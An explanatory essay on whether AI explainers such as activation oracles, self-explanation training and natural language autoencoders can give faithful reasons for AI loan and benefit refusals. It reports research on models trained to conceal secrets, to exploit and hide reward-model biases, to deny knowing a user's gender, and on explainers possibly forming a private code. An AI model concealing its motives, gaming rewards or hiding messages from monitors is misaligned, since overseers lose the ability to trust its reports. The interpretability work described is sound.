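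Most of these protections come from the institution, so replacing the officer with a model doesn't have to remove them. The lender can still be liable for giving a false reason and promise to treat missed payments consistently. A lawyer can ask for the model to be rerun on altered facts, though cross-examining it by asking it to explain itself again isn't useful, because that only produces more text.

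### When a model writes the reasons for a refusal

Suppose the lender replaces the network that read A's bank statements with a language model that both decides on the loan and writes the notice. A still suspects that the hospital payments counted against the application, but the only reason given in the notice is insufficient income.

The lender runs A's application 100 times unchanged and 100 times without the hospital payments, using fresh random draws each time. The model refuses 80 times in the first set and 30 times in the second, so the payments account for about 50 refusals. If the notices in the first set mention the hospital 10 times, the awareness ratio is 10 divided by 50, or 20 per cent. This is Nisbett and Wilson's measure applied to one applicant. When the lender removes the payments, it would also have to decide whether to add the money back to A's balance, because otherwise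 it would change only part of the record.

After a result like this, the lender should not send the notice, even though low income is a lawful ground and may have contributed. The lender should keep the chain of thought because it could be a better source than the notice. If it includes the inference that the hospital payments suggest unstable finances, A has a strong reason to ask for the rerun, but the absence of any reference to the payments is much weaker evidence that they played no part.

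The lender could also rely less on the model's account of its own reasoning by dividing the work as Leonelli proposed, with the language model only extracting facts. Young describes a similar method by Lyu and colleagues, in which the model translates a question into a computer program and running the program gives the answer. For a loan, a fixed formula could make the decision, and the notice could accurately state how. The model might still extract the wrong figures, but A could check those against the bank statements. Dividing the work this way suits a loan better than a benefit claim that depends on whether someone is too ill to work, because no simple formula can replace that judgement.

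The published rates come mostly from exam questions and puzzles with planted hints, so they are a poor estimate of how often a model's reasons would be wrong in loan or benefit cases. A benefits office could measure this directly before using the model by adding irrelevant remarks to old claims, such as a note that another official expected a refusal. It could then check how often the decision changed and whether the letter to the claimant mentioned the note. This test covers only the influences someone thought to plant. To detect others, the office would need to look for patterns in real decisions or find an explainer that does not depend on the model's own text.

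## Whether a second model can read out the first model's reasons

A lender that cannot rely on a language model's own account of a decision could train a second model to read the first one's activations and describe them in words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the idea of attaching an explainer to a decision system to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with its own "Explanation system". People had written MYCIN's rules, so the explainer could display the ones MYCIN had used, but a neural network has no such rules to display.

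### Training an activation oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to explain, which they call the target. Suppose the target is the language model that read A's bank statements. An analyst runs A's file through it and saves the activations from one layer at the words describing a hospital payment. The analyst then gives the copy, now called the oracle, a prompt containing the layer's number, one placeholder for each saved activation, and a question such as "Does this concern illness?" While the oracle processes the prompt, software adds each saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder:

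$$h'=h+\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, keeping its direction, and adds the result to *h*. For example, if *h* is (3, 4), with length 5, and *v* is (0, 2), then *v* becomes (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). The oracle receives these activations and the question, but not the file.

An untrained copy answers such questions badly, so Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the target had been told to take on a personality, such as a pirate's, and the oracle had to answer questions about the assistant's manner. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the saved activations, and any text can supply those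 answers. Training took 10 processor-hours for a target with 8 billion parameters and 90 processor-hours on a newer chip for one with 70 billion.

All these answers came from the text or its labels. Nobody knew what the activations represented, so nobody could train the oracle on that directly.

To test whether the oracle had learned to read activations anyway, Karvonen and colleagues used models trained to keep secrets. Some models gave hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. Other models followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method. On one of the three kinds of secret, however, a method using only the model's text did better than the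 oracle.

The oracle also made many wrong guesses and had not been trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds faults in the conversations and the token-prediction task used for training. It proposes using text the target wrote and activations from several layers, but says the largest gains will probably come from a better training task.

### Whether a model explains itself best

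In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) experimented on the target model and used the results as the correct answers for the explainer to predict. They gave the target multiple-choice questions with a hint, then removed the hint and recorded any change in its answer. They also swapped activations between sentences. A model normally completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", but it may answer "Italy" if some of its activations come from "Rome is the capital of".

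The table shows how often three explainers predicted the result exactly when the target was Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Explainer | Removing a hint | Swapping activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The trained copy explained Qwen much better than Meta's Llama did, but without training it could hardly explain itself at all.

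Explainers similar to the target model scored higher than a much larger one. When the task was to describe what particular patterns in Llama-3.1-8B's activations responded to, a trained copy of that model scored 76 out of 100, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 74 at best. On complete activations, the copy scored 50 and the larger model scored 34. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, did as well as the copy on both tasks.

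Other researchers disagree about how general this advantage is. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers help predict their behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds no such advantage. After training to predict their own behaviour and each other's, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes an experiment in which models predicted their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, no better than they predicted other models'.

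*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a copy's advantage in explaining the target model's activations follows from the architecture and is not evidence of introspection. A copy already uses the same internal coding as the target, while a different model must first learn to translate it. The Llama results fit this account, since a closely related model should share most of the coding.

Whether the copy introspects hardly matters to a lender. An outside firm that wants to read activations should probably start from a copy or close relative of the lender's model, so it will need the model's weights. An unrelated explainer may be good enough if the firm only wants to predict how the model behaves. The separate system that Doshi-Velez and Kortz proposed in 2017 could therefore remain a separate product, but its supplier would need some inside access to the lender's model.

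### Explainers that answer from their own knowledge

An explainer can also be right without reading anything from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined two earlier methods using questions such as which currency a country uses. An explainer trained to read Llama's activations answered 64 per cent correctly, and so did an ordinary Llama model given the original text and no activations. With Ministral, the explainer scored 61 per cent and the ordinary model 68 per cent.

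They then trained a target on biographies of invented people with invented tastes, so that an explainer could learn the facts only from the target's activations. Both methods scored zero. Next they taught the biographies to the explainer instead and applied it to a target that had never seen them. A faithful explainer should have scored zero, because the target did not know the facts. The trained explainer gave the answer in the biography between 12 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question.

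An explainer trained on thousands of articles about why banks refuse loans could make the same mistake. If asked about A, it might answer "high debts" because that is a common reason for refusal, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people choose a plausible cause for their own behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues' more broadly trained oracle did somewhat better on a similar test, in which invented people were randomly assigned real foods and sports as favourites. For models with public weights, it answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, up from 5 per cent before training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35 per cent correctly. The oracle had therefore read some information from the activations, but it was too inaccurate to write credit notices.

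### Reviewers who share a mistaken belief

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, described a more basic difficulty before anyone built these explainers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the camera image will look normal, but the AI may need to represent the theft internally to predict that image. They want to train a reporter that uses the AI's internal representations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

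The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A direct translator converts what the AI represents into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person who saw the same evidence would believe and gives that as its answer.

The same thing could happen with loans. Suppose a lender's network reads bank statements, some of which show payments to a company called Ashfield. Ashfield runs a private clinic, but all the lender's reviewers believe it sells furniture. The network has learned from past loans to treat payments to Ashfield like payments to hospitals. The lender trains a reporter on the reviewers' answers to the question "Does this file show medical treatment?"

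| Payment in the file | What the network represents | Reviewers' answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City hospital | Treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supermarket | No treatment | No | No | No |
| Ashfield | Treatment | No | Yes | No |

If no training file mentions Ashfield, both reporters score 100 per cent, so the scores give no reason to prefer either. If 5 files in 100 mention it, the direct translator scores 95 per cent and the human simulator still scores 100. Training would favour the human simulator, which repeats the reviewers' mistake. If A's file contains a payment to Ashfield, the human simulator will say the file shows no medical treatment, and the reviewers will find the answer convincing because they already believe it.

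More careful reviewers would solve the problem with Ashfield but not the general problem. Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and describe how each could fail.

One approach is to get answers from someone who knows more than the reviewers. In the vault, a person could try to fool the people watching the camera and then record what really happened. A lender could ask somebody who knows what Ashfield does. This would rule out a reporter that simulated ordinary reviewers, but not one that simulated the best-informed person possible. That reporter would fail only when the network relied on a pattern that nobody understood.

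AI assistants could teach the reviewers to understand such patterns too. However, discovering and explaining patterns may take much more work than training a network to learn them from data. The lender might have to use far more computing to teach its reviewers than it used to train the network.

A more speculative remedy is to search for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions, and have people adopt them. But the most accurate picture might not include ideas like "diamond" or "medical treatment", so people using it could no longer answer the original question.

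Other remedies are meant to make training favour the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers. For instance, the lender could reward a reporter whose answers vary with the network's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the answers a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without describing it.

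These counterexamples show what could happen but don't tell us how often it does. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case where it fails, because they want methods that will still work for much more capable systems. Activation oracles are exposed to the problem because their training answers come from text that people can read. Li, Guo and colleagues' explainers are less exposed when they predict the results of experiments. If removing the Ashfield payment changes the network's decision, the correct answer records that change, whatever the reviewers believe. But experiments on the network can't supply the correct answer to a question about the world, such as whether A was ill.

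### Training without labelled answers

Researchers at Anthropic found a way to train an explainer without questions or labelled answers in the main stage. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together. The verbalizer, *V*, turns an activation *h* into a short text. The reconstructor, *R*, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Their joint score is

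$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(V(h))\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the pair's error is 0.3, the score is 0.7. Their explainers reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reduces the incentive to repeat the reviewers' mistake. If the verbalizer described the Ashfield payment as furniture, its description would omit the activation's resemblance to those for hospital payments, and the reconstructor would probably rebuild the activation less accurately. The two models could avoid this penalty by developing a private code in which "furniture" meant illness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

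The explanations still contain many false statements. Given an extract about Korean history, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the extract did not mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims did not fall as training continued. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but not claims about what the target was inferring. The errors matter more for a credit notice than for research, because the applicant needs a specific detail, such as which payment counted.

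Some of what influences a decision may also be impossible to put into words. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) compares language models to people, who are aware of only a small part of what their brains do. The paper's method, the Jacobian lens, measures how an activation affects what the model later writes and averages this over many contexts to identify the concepts the model is ready to express (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, commenting on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), note that these reportable concepts lie in a band of intermediate layers.

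According to MindBlog, the paper argues that most of the model's processing remains automatic and inaccessible. If the Ashfield payment lowered A's score through that processing, an accurate description of the reportable concepts could still omit the payment.

### Planted motives and edited explanations

The best evidence that these explainers read more than the text comes from models that conceal something researchers already know about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented research about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The research listed 52 biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. AI agents using the verbalizer could discover this motive without access to the training data. But the choice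 of layer mattered a great deal, as a verbalizer trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases and never reward models.

A lender could do something similar by training a copy of its model to penalise customers of a certain shop, then checking whether the explainer named the shop. Karvonen and colleagues warn that planted secrets are simpler than what a model learns in ordinary training, so passing this test would be encouraging but not conclusive. If the explainer failed, the lender would have a good reason not to use it.

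An examiner can also test an explanation by using it to predict decisions in new cases. If the explanation is that A's hospital payments led to the refusal, removing similar payments from other files should change some decisions. But this tests only behavioural faithfulness, so it could not distinguish Elm Bank's model from Oak Bank's, which marks people down for probably being women.

To test computational faithfulness, the examiner has to change the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyme about a carrot, and the verbalizer's text suggested that it was planning to end with "rabbit". They edited the text so that it described a mouse, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference, *Δ*, to the model's own activation:

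$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},\qquad \Delta=R(\text{edited text})-R(\text{original text})$$

Here *α* sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough change, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. However, the change worked only about half the time.

Perhaps the change had only made the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions indicated a reward for even ones. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text, and altering the activations to match, made odd numbers much more common. The edit mentioned no particular number, so this is better evidence that the text described something the model was using. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through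 Anthropic's public service.

In A's case, the examiner could change "medical treatment" to "furniture" in the explanation and alter the network's activations at the Ashfield payment to match. Suppose the network refuses A in 80 of 100 runs before this edit and in 30 after it, while random edits of the same size leave the figure near 80. The explanation would then have identified something the decision depended on. If the examiner's edit had no effect, the explanation might be wrong, or the examiner might have chosen the wrong layer.

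This test could also help with Oak Bank if its model were a neural network. Karvonen and colleagues tried their method on models that treated the user as a man or a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. One oracle with narrower training identified the gender 91 per cent of the time, but the next-best training setting reached only 65 per cent. An examiner could use such an oracle to find out whether Oak Bank's network represents an applicant's gender. The examiner would still have to change that representation and see whether the score moved, because a network can represent something without using it.

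### What changes from the 2017 design

An activation explainer needs access to the model's internals, whereas the system that Doshi-Velez and Kortz outlined can work from the model's answers alone. But the explainer can look for steps that no query would reveal. A lender that uses a model through another company's online service will not normally receive the activations. Access is easier when the model's weights are public. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles also worked on modified versions of the models they were trained to explain, so a specialist firm might build one explainer for many lenders that had adapted the same public model.

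Explaining a long file would take a lot of computation. Anthropic's verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token loan file would produce about 5 million tokens. Somebody would have to choose which parts of the file to examine, and could overlook the payment that affected the decision.

The second model is also opaque, whereas a person can read the rule that LIME or Anchors produces and find a case where it fails. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nobody can tell which part of an activation led their verbalizer to write a particular explanation, and that the verbalizer could make inferences that go beyond what the activation contains. A regulator that distrusts the lender's model therefore has similar grounds to distrust the explainer, especially when the explainer began as a copy of that model. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that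 people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

At present, these explainers are better at suggesting what to test than at supplying reasons for a notice. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the verbalizer's texts referred to Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to search for faulty training examples, and they found some that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Similarly, if an explanation mentions illness, a lender could remove the payment from A's file and rerun the decision. The lender could then base the notice to A on the rerun, which it can repeat for a regulator. But if the explainer never mentions illness, the lender may not think to run the test.
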